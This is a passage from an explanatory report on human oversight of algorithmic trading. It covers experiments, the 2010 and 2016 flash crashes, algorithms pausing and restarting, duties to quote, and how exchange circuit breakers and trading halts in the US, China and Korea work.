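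These results are only loosely relevant to supervising a live system. The robots never malfunctioned, so participants had no erroneous orders like Knight Capital's to catch. The measure of error was the gap between the market price and the fundamental value. That gap depends on everyone's trading and can be large even if every order is what its owner intended. The participants were also students with brief training, trading in periods of a few minutes.

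### Algorithms that react to news first

An experiment in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) shows the opposite error, a sound response that comes too late. Participants traded an asset whose final value was either high or low, and a public announcement partway through trading revealed information about that value. Some markets had only human traders, while in others an algorithm replaced the trader with the most cash and assets.

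One algorithm posted offers to buy and sell, like a market maker. The second waited for people to post offers and accepted the profitable ones. After the announcement, the second algorithm could accept offers at the old price before the people who had posted them could cancel.

Some participants valued the asset more than others, so Corgnet and colleagues could measure how much of the possible gain from trade each market achieved. Human-only markets achieved 35%. Markets with an algorithm that posted offers achieved 60%, but the algorithm kept almost all of the extra gain. Markets with an algorithm that accepted offers achieved 43%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and the average human earned less than in the human-only markets. With either algorithm, prices were less volatile and tracked the asset's true value more closely.

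The experiment by Corgnet and colleagues supports letting software withdraw outdated quotes without waiting for a person. It doesn't test supervision, because nobody could stop or correct the algorithms and both worked as designed. Faster reactions to accurate public news improved prices in the experiment. If the news had been a false rumour, like the one of 7 April 2025, the fastest trader would have been the first to trade on it.

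### When the New York floor closed

The New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 and continued trading electronically. Its parent company had announced the closure five days earlier, after several employees tested positive for Covid-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). The floor began to reopen on 26 May, so the exchange had operated without its floor traders for two months during a period of severe stress.

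Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to estimate what those traders had contributed. They applied a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected shares with the change in similar unaffected ones:

$$(\text{NYSE}_{\text{after}} - \text{NYSE}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{Nasdaq}_{\text{after}} - \text{Nasdaq}_{\text{before}})$$

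When the New York Stock Exchange lost its human floor traders, its spreads widened and its pricing errors grew relative to Nasdaq shares, which served as the comparison group because Nasdaq has no trading floor. A pricing error here is a gap between the market price and an estimate of what the price should have been, not a wrong order. *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a summary from Roesch's university, the University at Buffalo, puts the increase in pricing errors at 2–6%.

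The subtraction removes only the pandemic effects that were equal on both exchanges, which list different companies. Kolchin reports in *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* that volatility during the pandemic widened the average spread by 53%. If the pandemic hit New York companies even slightly harder than Nasdaq companies, the comparison could show a gap of a few percent that had nothing to do with the floor. Ringgenberg and colleagues also examined two partial reopenings with different characteristics, and concluded that meeting in person helps traders pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

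An earlier interruption, on 8 July 2015, was free of the pandemic's effects. The exchange suspended all trading for more than three and a half hours. SEC figures show that the average spread on its listed shares rose from 18.3 to 26.9 basis points within about 20 minutes, while Nasdaq spreads rose only modestly. However, this doesn't isolate the human contribution, because the suspension took the exchange's software out of the market along with its people.

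*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) also studied the 2020 closure but reached almost the opposite conclusion. It looked only at the closing auction, which sets the day's final price. Ordinary traders had to submit their auction orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could enter or change orders until ten seconds before the 4 p.m. close. The exchange publishes a provisional price and volume during those last minutes so that traders can judge how the auction is going. While the floor was closed, the volume already matched at 3:55 rose from 56% to 84% of the final total, and the gap between the provisional and final prices shrank by about 31%. Nasdaq showed no significant change, and the improvement disappeared when the floor reopened, so it is hard to explain by the pandemic alone.

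The two findings are compatible because floor traders did different jobs at different times of day. During normal trading they passed on information and handled clients' orders with some discretion. At the close they had a privilege that left everyone else uncertain. Hu and Murphy note in a later version of their paper that its flexibility lets traders create last-minute imbalances as well as reduce them. They also suggest that the privilege may partly subsidise firms that have to keep spreads narrow during the day.

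The closure of the trading floor is some evidence for keeping people involved in a crisis, particularly people who talk to clients and each other. It is weak evidence for having people supervise algorithms, since floor traders mostly made and negotiated trades. A risk manager watching an algorithm from a separate office may have none of the information that made floor traders useful.

### Funds run by people and funds run by rules

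*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 9,000 discretionary and systematic hedge funds between 1996 and 2014. In a discretionary fund, a manager makes the day-to-day decisions, while in a systematic fund, a computer follows rules with little or no daily intervention. Among macro funds, which bet on broad moves in currencies, bonds and other markets, the systematic ones did better before any adjustment for risk, but discretionary funds did better among those that trade equities.

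Harvey and colleagues then subtracted the return that an investor could have earned by taking well-known risks, such as holding shares or bonds. The last column of the table shows the remaining return divided by its volatility.

| Fund type | Annual return after risk adjustment | Volatility | Return per point of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Discretionary macro | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
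| Systematic equity | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Discretionary equity | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic funds do slightly better in the last column, but Harvey and colleagues treat the two approaches as similar once they allow for volatility. All four researchers worked at, or had close ties to, Man Group, a company that runs systematic funds. They classified a fund as systematic if its description contained a word such as "algorithm", "model" or "computer", which is a rough guide to who made the decisions.

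Much of the macro result depends on one adjustment. Macro funds tended to hold positions that pay off when markets swing sharply. Like insurance, these positions lose money on average, so Harvey and colleagues gave the funds credit for that cost. The credit was 3.2 percentage points a year for systematic macro funds and 1.3 points for discretionary ones, and this difference accounts for more than half of the gap between them. Without the adjustment, the result would be much less favourable to rule-based trading, but that change would not be new evidence about errors.

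More fundamentally, returns are a poor measure of error because sound trades can lose money and mistakes can be profitable. For example, a trader might accidentally sell twice as many shares as intended just before the price falls. Over many years, errors should still lower a fund's average return, but normal price movements hide the effect.

Suppose human review saves a fund 0.2% a year. An otherwise similar fund has no review, and both funds' returns vary independently with a standard deviation of 10% a year. The difference in average returns reaches twice its standard error only after

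$$\left(\frac{2 \times \sqrt{2} \times 10}{0.2}\right)^2 = 20{,}000 \text{ years}$$

Averaging returns across many funds considerably shortens the time needed to tell whether human involvement reduces trading errors, but the gain is limited because funds with similar strategies tend to rise and fall together. Counting wrong, missed and late orders directly would give an answer far sooner.

### Overrides

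The fund comparison also can't show whether people improve an algorithm when they overrule it. To find out, a firm would have to record the algorithm's order, the order a person sent instead, and the information available at the time. Public evidence consists mostly of single cases, like the Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings.

There is better evidence that some people distrust algorithms for weak reasons. Harvey and colleagues found that some large investors avoided systematic funds partly or entirely, although the funds' past performance did not justify this. In Corgnet and colleagues' experiment, participants with more negative attitudes towards robots made more trading mistakes in markets that included an algorithm, and earned less than similar people in human-only markets. None of these people were supervising an algorithm, but a supervisor with the same attitude might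 be too quick to interfere with one that was working properly.

### Where human judgement helps, and where it fails

People are most likely to be useful when they know something that the software doesn't. The floor closure is the best evidence for this in an unfamiliar crisis, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. A person can also realise that a price feed is wrong because the number makes no sense, but they still have to choose a sensible response. In one of Leaver and Reader's examples, which they classified as a decision-making problem, somebody noticed an incorrect input and used the nearest settlement price until the true value was available.

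Inattention is the clearest evidence against relying on people. In Leaver and Reader's data, lapses of attention played a part in 213 of the 750 incidents, or 28%, more than any other specific cause. Poor decision-making played a part in only 27, 17 of which they linked to biased thinking. Both counts are probably too low, because employees can report a mistyped price more easily than their own overconfidence. The two researchers also agreed less often about which incidents involved poor decisions than about the other categories.

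Evidence of overconfidence relies more on argument. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) discusses a fund that ran into trouble while relying on borrowing and its manager's judgement. It argues that a borrowing limit in such a fund is only a policy that somebody has to respect under stress, and that a manager can become more convinced of a view as evidence against it accumulates. A properly governed algorithm must have a written objective, so staff can measure whether the algorithm has drifted from it. This is a good argument for hard limits, but a firm can apply the same limits to trades that people choose.

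Experienced traders can also be slow to accept a loss. *Human vs. machine* (Liaudinskas, 2022) compared human day traders on the Copenhagen stock exchange with algorithms that traded in a similar way. By the end of the day, the humans had sold an average of 28% of their winning positions but only 17% of their losing ones. The algorithms showed no significant difference. The gap among humans was wider on colder days, while the weather did not affect the algorithms, which suggests a psychological cause. If supervisors share this reluctance, they may wait too long to stop an algorithm that is losing money.

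Panic would lead to the opposite mistake, stopping a sound algorithm because prices look frightening. Asparouhova and colleagues found that participants stopped more robots after periods when prices had strayed further from the fundamental value, although the result was only marginally significant. Some of these participants may have panicked, while others may have been right that their robot's instructions no longer suited the market. Telling the two apart would require knowing what each robot would have earned if left running.

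## What happens to the market when firms pause their algorithms to reassess?

One firm's pause makes little difference to a large market, but when many firms pause at once, sellers cannot find enough buyers and prices can fall much further than any news would justify. This happened in American shares on 6 May 2010 and in sterling on 7 October 2016. Both falls began too quickly for human reassessment to have caused them, but people's decisions probably affected how long some firms stayed out of the market.

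### How one pause leads to another

A market maker that suspects its data are wrong has good reason to stop trading, because it avoids buying at a false price and gives up only a few minutes of profit. But a fund that has to sell during those minutes finds fewer bids and gets a worse price, a cost the market maker doesn't bear.

One pause can also set off the next. Suppose ten market makers each bid for the same quantity, and a steady flow of selling pushes the price down by 0.5% a minute. If the move is inversely proportional to the number of firms still bidding, $n$, it becomes

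$$\text{move per minute} = 0.5\% \times \frac{10}{n}$$

Each firm's software pauses once the one-minute price move reaches a set threshold. The most cautious firm's threshold is 0.5%, and when it pauses, the move grows to 0.56%. If the other firms' thresholds are 0.55%, 0.60%, 0.65% and so on, the second firm then pauses too, the move grows to 0.63%, and the rest follow until nobody is bidding. If the thresholds are 0.1 percentage points apart instead, the second firm's is 0.6%, so only the first firm pauses.

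The danger therefore depends on how similar the firms' thresholds are, and no firm knows its rivals' settings. Forced selling can spread in a similar way. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* cites August 2007, when one or more large quantitative funds had to sell shares quickly. Many separately managed funds with similar holdings lost money as a result, although they were connected only through the market price.

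### The futures market on 6 May 2010

The SEC and the CFTC, the American futures regulator, released their joint official account of the 2010 flash crash that September as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote much of that account and also analyze every trade in the main S&P 500 futures contract on May 6 and the three days before.

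Prices were already volatile. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

Volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Total volume was therefore about 55,000 contracts, so the algorithm, at 9% of volume, could have sold almost 5,000 more.

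The same company had made a similar sale within the previous year. According to the joint report, it used manual trading and several algorithms that used price and time as well as volume, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, or fewer than 250 a minute. On 6 May the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute.

The traders who normally bridge the gap between buyers and sellers could not hold that many contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts and around 190 slower market makers. Over all four days, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts. At the pace of the earlier sale, the company would have sold at most 3,250 contracts in the same 13 minutes, which these traders could have held. Other firms bought futures on 6 May, but many sold shares at the same time to protect themselves,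 which spread the fall to the stock market.

By 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the quantity at the start of the day. CME's software then paused trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level, would move the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no orders could be filled until the exchange reopened with an auction. Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had nearly returned to their level before the drop.

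A five-second pause is too short for a person to read a 50-word alert, so software probably placed most of the new bids. The fund company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts while the price was rising. Since the largest seller had not stopped, the price must have turned because buyers came back. CME Group (2010) later urged regulators to require similar brief pauses in other markets. However, it had an interest in defending its own safeguard, and one case is not enough to establish that the pause caused the recovery.

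### Shares kept falling after the futures recovered

Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds continued to fall after the futures had begun to recover. Software at many of the firms that normally bid for them had paused trading when prices moved beyond preset thresholds. The firms had designed these pauses to give traders and risk managers time to assess the market before restarting.

According to the joint report, the staff had to work out whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, whether the firm had reached its position or loss limits, and whether its systems could cope with the volume. Because so many securities were falling together, some also feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

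Staff also had to guess which trades the exchanges would later cancel. Suppose a share had been trading at $40, and a firm bought it at $15 and resold it at $38 during the recovery. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have sold a share it didn't own. Buying one at $40 to replace it would turn a $23 profit into a $2 loss. So even a trader who was certain that $15 was far too low had a reason not to bid.

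Some firms widened their quotes, some reduced the quantity they offered, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand but had to concentrate on a few securities because volume had increased almost tenfold.

Orders to sell at any price then traded against whatever bids were left. Some of these bids were "stub quotes", such as a bid of one cent, which market makers posted to meet their duty to quote and didn't expect anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. The exchanges and FINRA cancelled those trades after the close. Most securities had returned to reasonable prices by 3:00.

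### Did human reassessment deepen the fall?

Firms pausing to reassess probably didn't cause the fall in the futures market. The share-trading firms paused in response to that fall, so their reassessment can't have started it. Within the futures market, Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in traders' holdings with changes in price. The relationship stayed the same for high-frequency traders when prices collapsed, but changed for the slower market makers. Shortly before the five-second pause in trading, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought minutes earlier. Those sales added to the fall, but they fit the traders' usual habit of keeping their holdings small.

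The claim is more plausible for individual shares, which reached their worst prices after futures had begun to recover, when staff at some firms were still carrying out checks. But buyers could have been missing for several reasons, and the effect on the market would have been the same in each case.

| Why a firm is not buying | Records that would show it | Evidence from 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
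| Software paused automatically | Log of the pause and what triggered it | Firms' accounts to investigators |
| Staff chose to stay out | Time when the software was ready to restart, and time when somebody allowed it | Firms' accounts, without published times |
| The firm reached an ordinary risk limit | Holdings that stop growing at about the same size as on other days | Measured for futures by Kirilenko and colleagues |

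The human delay is the gap between the two times in the middle row. Trading records can't show this delay. The records Kirilenko and colleagues used include only completed trades, so a trader who cancelled every bid looks the same as one whose bids nobody accepted.

Reassessment also helped to end the crisis. The joint report links the return of buyers to the time firms had to check their data and systems. If human approval had not been required, some software might have resumed trading sooner. Other software might have stayed out longer, with prices still beyond its thresholds and nobody there to override it.

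### Sterling just after midnight

Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016. The Bank for International Settlements published the main investigation, *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016*, in 2017.

Heavy selling began at 00:07:03. Over the next eight seconds the price fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494, but trading remained orderly. About £252 million changed hands on one of the main platforms used by banks, and the spread hardly moved.

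At 00:07:15 CME's futures exchange paused sterling trading for ten seconds, and spreads widened sharply in the spot market, where traders exchange currencies for immediate delivery. By 00:07:34 bids had run out on several platforms. Seven seconds later sterling traded at $1.1491.

The BIS could not separate the effect of the futures pause from that of the price fall just before it. However, some market makers used futures to set their quotes and to hedge, so a pause on one exchange could lead their software to withdraw from others. The futures market paused again for two minutes at 00:09:29 and for ten seconds at 00:11:57.

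The low came 38 seconds after the selling began. Someone who spent 12 seconds reading an alert would have had 26 seconds left to work out what was happening, decide and act, so human reassessment is unlikely to explain much of the fall. Mechanical selling is a better explanation. BIS estimates that between the high and the low, dealers hedging their options and clients with stop orders may have needed to sell up to £3.5 billion, compared with total trading of just over £2 billion in ten minutes on the two platforms studied.

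People had more influence on the recovery. Firms that stopped quoting stayed out for two to 30 minutes. Some of their systems restarted automatically when conditions improved, but many needed a manager to override the halt. Even the shortest halt lasted three times as long as sterling's fall to its low. Sterling was back above $1.20 within a minute, but the cost of trading stayed erratic until about 00:20.

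The time of day made these decisions harder. Sterling trades mostly during London and New York hours, and at some firms the staff on duty elsewhere had less experience with it. They probably had lower risk limits and may have known less about which algorithms suited the conditions. Some traders also held back because they feared that dealing so far from earlier prices would break conduct rules. The BIS thinks that inexperience may have added to the fall and delayed the recovery. That view relies on what market participants said, and the timing fits the delay better than the fall. *Market Functioning* (Salmon, 2017), a speech by the Bank of England's head of markets, also describes how both human and automated traders withdrew.

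Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018), in *Flash Crash in an OTC Market*, show why dealers had trouble staying in the market. They studied reports of currency derivatives, mostly contracts to exchange sterling and dollars at a later date. During the crash, dealers' trading volume fell to less than 1% of its normal level, and the cost of buying and then selling rose about 60-fold.

Dealers usually pass on the risk from client trades by trading with one another. Trades between dealers fell from 61% to 2% of transactions, and dealers could effectively hedge only 31% of their client trades. Each dealer's withdrawal therefore gave the others a good reason to withdraw. Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms took part in 98% of the remaining volume, up from 35%, but they offered sellers worse prices.

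BIS found no material losses at any systemically important institution. Several firms attributed this to changes they had made to their risk settings after the Swiss franc's sudden jump in January 2015. If pauses were among the reasons, they protected the firms that used them but meant worse prices for anyone who had to sell sterling in those minutes.

Sellers have had less difficulty in more recent periods of stress. In April 2025, people could still trade S&P 500 futures even though the order book was thin. The published figures cover the whole market, so they can't show whether every firm offered a little less or some firms stopped while others continued.

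### Trading less instead of stopping

A market maker that doubts the price can keep bidding at a discount. If it thinks there is a probability $q$ that the price will soon fall by a fraction $J$, and otherwise expects no change, it breaks even on average at a discount of

$$s = qJ$$

With a 10% chance of a 5% fall, the discount is 0.5%. On a purchase of $1 million, the firm gains $5,000 nine times out of ten and loses $45,000 the tenth time. If it also cuts the purchase to $100,000, its worst loss in this example is $4,500. A fund that needs to sell gets a poor price for a small amount, but that is far better than a bid of one cent.

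This protects the firm only if it has a reasonable idea of $q$ and $J$. If its data feed is broken, it may not know what price to discount from, and a full stop makes more sense. Quotes can also become so wide that they are hardly better than no quotes. A trade that normally costs $100 would have cost about $6,000 at the prices Schroeder and colleagues measured.

During the sterling crash, some firms stayed active throughout while their software temporarily widened its quotes. Others widened their quotes at first, then withdrew when further safeguards triggered. BIS doesn't compare the two groups' losses, so its account doesn't show whether staying active was expensive.

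FCA research on small flash crashes and sudden rises in British shares, summarised by Schroeder and colleagues, offers some further support. High-frequency traders initially traded against the price move and then joined it, while large investment banks traded heavily in its direction. Both groups nevertheless kept some orders in the market.

A staged restart applies the same idea to resuming trading. A firm could return at one-eighth of its normal size and double it every minute unless a limit triggers. It would reach full size after three minutes and offer an average of 29% of its usual quantity until then, while a firm that spent those minutes waiting for a manager would offer nothing. The manager could approve the sequence in advance and keep the power to stop it, and a mistake in the first minute would involve only an eighth of the usual quantity. It is unclear how well this would work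 in a real crisis, because the automatic restarts in the sterling crash were not a controlled test.

### Duties to keep quoting

A firm can choose any of these alternatives itself, but it has little reason to consider what its absence costs other traders. An exchange or regulator can pay it to stay in the market or require it to. During the 2010 crash, the futures market had no such requirement. The share markets did, but it achieved little because it didn't limit how far a quote could be from the market price, so firms could meet it with stub quotes. American exchanges banned stub quotes later that year.

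Two months after the crash, the trading firms Getco, Virtu and Knight proposed stricter rules to the SEC. According to InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?*, they wanted market makers to quote at the best available price at least 5% of the time. In a trading day of six and a half hours, that is less than 20 minutes. Unless the rule measured presence over much shorter periods, a market maker could have met the target in the morning and been absent for the entire crash. The firms also suggested requiring market makers to post orders of a set size at staggered prices. This would probably have helped more, because it would have put bids between the normal price and one cent.

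The best evidence on whether such schemes work comes from France. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, examined 148 crashes in 37 large French shares during 2013. Most were probably minor compared with the 2010 flash crash. In the example they describe in detail, a share fell 2.35% in 15 minutes and then partly recovered.

The exchange paid rebates to electronic traders who agreed to quote both buying and selling prices and to trade a minimum volume against orders from others. When a single share crashed, these market makers did not supply enough liquidity to prevent it. When several shares crashed together, they made the falls worse. Market makers at investment banks began to sell, while those at specialist high-frequency firms contributed mainly through how they changed their quotes. Slower traders bought at the reduced prices.

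Bellia and colleagues conclude that the market makers' fear of buying from better-informed sellers outweighed the rebate. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on a modest payment, particularly in a market-wide fall, but it is less informative about a strict duty with penalties. Other research has reached more positive conclusions about high-frequency traders. One study that Bellia and colleagues discuss found that these traders supplied liquidity on average during extreme price moves, but took it when several shares moved at once.

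A strict duty to quote could force a firm to keep buying until it ran out of capital, so rules usually allow exceptions. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require many algorithmic market makers to quote for at least half of the trading day. The rules lift this duty in exceptional circumstances, including when extreme volatility triggers safeguards for most of a market's securities. The exemption prevents ruinous losses, but it can apply just when sellers most need buyers. A less drastic exemption would still require market makers to quote under stress but let them quote wider spreads and smaller quantities.

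Even a duty that market makers obeyed would have had limited effect in May 2010. In the minutes before the futures market paused, long-term investors tried to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. High-frequency traders and market makers were willing to hold 6,000 contracts. If a rule had doubled that amount, they could have absorbed 40% of the difference. A price limit on the fund company's algorithm would have reduced the selling, but the hedge would have taken longer to finish.

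## Do exchange trading halts give people useful time to think?

A halt of several minutes gives staff time to check prices and positions without losing trades to faster rivals, who must stop too. Markets grew calmer after the US halts of March 2020, but no study has established that this was because people had time to think. A halt can also do harm if traders rush to sell before it begins, or if it stops one market and leaves a related one open.

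A reviewer who needs a minute for each flagged order can check 15 during a 15-minute halt, but could not have finished one during the five-second futures pause of 2010.

### The American rules

The United States has one halt for the whole market and another for single shares. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the American exchanges and FINRA with advice from six large financial firms, describes the market-wide halt. Every second, software compares the S&P 500 with its previous close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% does so again. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

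The rule for single shares, known as limit up-limit down, stops trades outside a band around a reference price, which is the average trade price of the past five minutes. Software updates the reference only when it would change by at least 1%. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current widths:

| Previous closing price | Shares in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000, and actively traded funds | Other shares and funds |
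|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day the bands double for the first group, and for cheap shares in the second.

### From a falling price to a reopening

Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $25.00, so its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. Bad news arrives at 11:00:00. The lowest offer drops to $23.75 and the highest bid is $23.50, which puts the share in a "limit state". Buyers now have 15 seconds to take the shares on offer at $23.75. If they do, or if the sellers withdraw, trading carries on. Otherwise trading in the share pauses at 11:00:15 for five minutes.

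During the pause, the exchange that lists the share collects orders for an auction. It looks for the price at which the most shares can change hands:

| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.00 | 20,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 |
| $23.50 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| **$23.25** | **50,000** | **50,000** | **50,000** |
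| $23.00 | 65,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |

The share reopens at $23.25, down 7%, and the new band runs from $22.09 to $24.41.

In 2025, 10,763 of 97,195 limit states became pauses, or about 43 per trading day, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee. The other 89% ended within 15 seconds without a pause. Since a person needs about 12 seconds just to read an alert, software probably resolved nearly all of these.

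European exchanges generally go straight to an auction. If the next trade would be priced too far from the last trade or the last auction, the exchange stops continuous trading and collects orders for a few minutes. It usually ends this "volatility auction" at a random moment so nobody can time a last-second order. Each exchange sets its own thresholds, and the EU has no equivalent of the American market-wide halt.

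### Hundreds of shares and funds on 24 August 2015

American shares fell steeply at the open on 24 August 2015, after heavy losses in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 single-security pauses in 471 shares and funds, an average of 2.7 each. Most were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. The S&P 500 fell by less than 6%, so the market-wide halt did not trigger.

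Part of the trouble came from how software set the first reference price of the day. If a fund opened without a trade, the software used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which can be far from a fair price when quotes are wide. For example, if a fund is worth $30 but the only quotes at the open are a bid of $16 and an offer of $34, the midpoint is $25. With a 5% band, nobody can pay more than $26.25, and a buyer willing to pay the fair price sets off a pause. The exchanges have since changed the rule, and software now starts from the previous day's close when a fund opens without a trade.

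A person could have seen within five minutes that some of these prices were absurd. Acting on that was harder, because market makers in a fund normally protect themselves by trading the shares it holds, and trading in some of those shares was also paused or had not yet started.

### China's two triggers

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market until the next day. On 4 January the index reached the 7% limit about seven minutes after trading resumed from the 5% halt. On 7 January it reached both limits within half an hour of the open, and investors could trade for less than 15 minutes that day.

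*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility. This result may not apply to other countries, because the sample covers only two days and individual investors dominate Chinese trading.

The United States had a similar experience with closely spaced triggers. On 27 October 1997, when the American breaker was first used, a 4.5% fall stopped trading for 30 minutes. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the second trigger, at about 7%, closed the market. The MWCB Working Group describes a consensus afterwards that the thresholds were too low, and a belief that setting them so close together may have added to the selling.

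### The magnet effect

Someone who expects a halt and needs cash has a reason to sell before it starts. If enough people do this, their selling pushes prices towards the level that triggers the halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model how the prospect of a halt can push prices down even if nobody panics. More optimistic investors borrow to hold more shares. They can't cut their holdings during a halt if bad news arrives, so they sell as a halt becomes likely. The buyers have to be more pessimistic investors, who will pay only a lower price. According to an MIT Sloan summary, the researchers compared the same model market with and without a breaker, which isolates the breaker's effect in a way that real data rarely can. In the model, volatility rises sharply near the trigger, which makes the trigger easier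 to reach.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size. If an index follows a random walk with no overall direction, the chance that it falls by a further $b$ within $t$ minutes is

$$2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{b}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical move in one minute and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Daily volatility of 5% corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.25%. The table shows the chance of reaching the next trigger within 30 minutes of reopening, first at that volatility and then if nervous selling doubles it. It assumes that the index reopens exactly where it stopped.

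| Distance to the next trigger | Normal crisis volatility | Doubled volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (China, 5% to 7%) | 14% | 47% |
| 6 points (United States, 7% to 13%) | About 0.001% | 3% |

A gap of two percentage points between triggers is therefore dangerous even if the magnet effect is moderate. The American triggers are much further apart, and the second halts trading for only another 15 minutes, whereas China's closed the market until the next day.

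The effect is hard to find in real markets because a market close to its trigger has usually been falling fast, and would be volatile with or without a breaker. Chen and colleagues report that their data support the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied shares that hit their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within three percentage points of the market-wide trigger. The sample was small, and shares that rise to their ceiling while the market collapses are unusual.

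The type of trigger may also matter. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical study, finds that a halt triggered by a set level of volatility attracts prices less than one triggered by a price. Traders can easily see that the index is half a point from a 7% fall, but they have more trouble telling how close volatility is to a limit.

### Four halts in March 2020

American exchanges halted trading market-wide four times in eight trading days as the pandemic spread. The times and index levels come from the MWCB Working Group.

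| Date | Halt began | Day's low, reached after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | –8.0% | –7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | –9.6% | –9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | –12.2% | –12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | –9.8% | –5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt. Investors were learning about a real economic disaster, so lower prices may have been correct, and the falls don't show that the halts failed. A better test is whether prices moved more smoothly and reflected the news more accurately afterwards.

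The Working Group found that second-to-second volatility fell quickly after each reopening to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. It concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm, though its members run the halts or trade through them. Volatility is also normally highest just after the open and then declines, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the open, so some of the drop would probably have happened without the halts.

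A study by WFE, the exchanges' global trade body, used detailed trade and quote data and found that after trading resumed, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices carried more information. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and spreads rose immediately after reopening, but trading volume also rose and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen hardest. These results are compatible if trading conditions were poor in the first minutes and improved later in the day. Neither study had an ideal comparison, because no American shares trade normally during a market-wide halt.

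Over 28% of companies listed on the two main American exchanges also had at least one single-share pause in March, up from 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

WFE found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, rather than rushing to trade as the magnet effect predicts. The Working Group also rejected the effect, because the index fell past 7% on all four days and then settled at levels unrelated to either trigger. That argument is weak because the theory concerns what traders do before a halt. On 16 March the breaker triggered one second after the open, before most S&P 500 companies had held their opening auctions, so there was almost no regular trading in which anyone could have rushed.

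The 18 March halt is the most useful test. The market slid for about two hours beforehand, so traders had plenty of time to anticipate the halt. In the last few minutes before it, the quantity on offer at the best prices was similar to January's for most types of security. On 11 March, the index fell by 6.07% and then reversed before reaching the trigger. Both days are evidence against a strong magnet effect at the 7% level, but two days can't rule out a moderate one.

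### Korea pauses the programs first

South Korea used its trading halts more often in 2026 than the United States has in almost 40 years. When the main index, the KOSPI, falls 8%, a circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes and a 10-minute auction follows, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). A 15% fall triggers the same halt and auction, and a 20% fall closes the market. On 6 November, the breaker triggered three minutes after the open. It was the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

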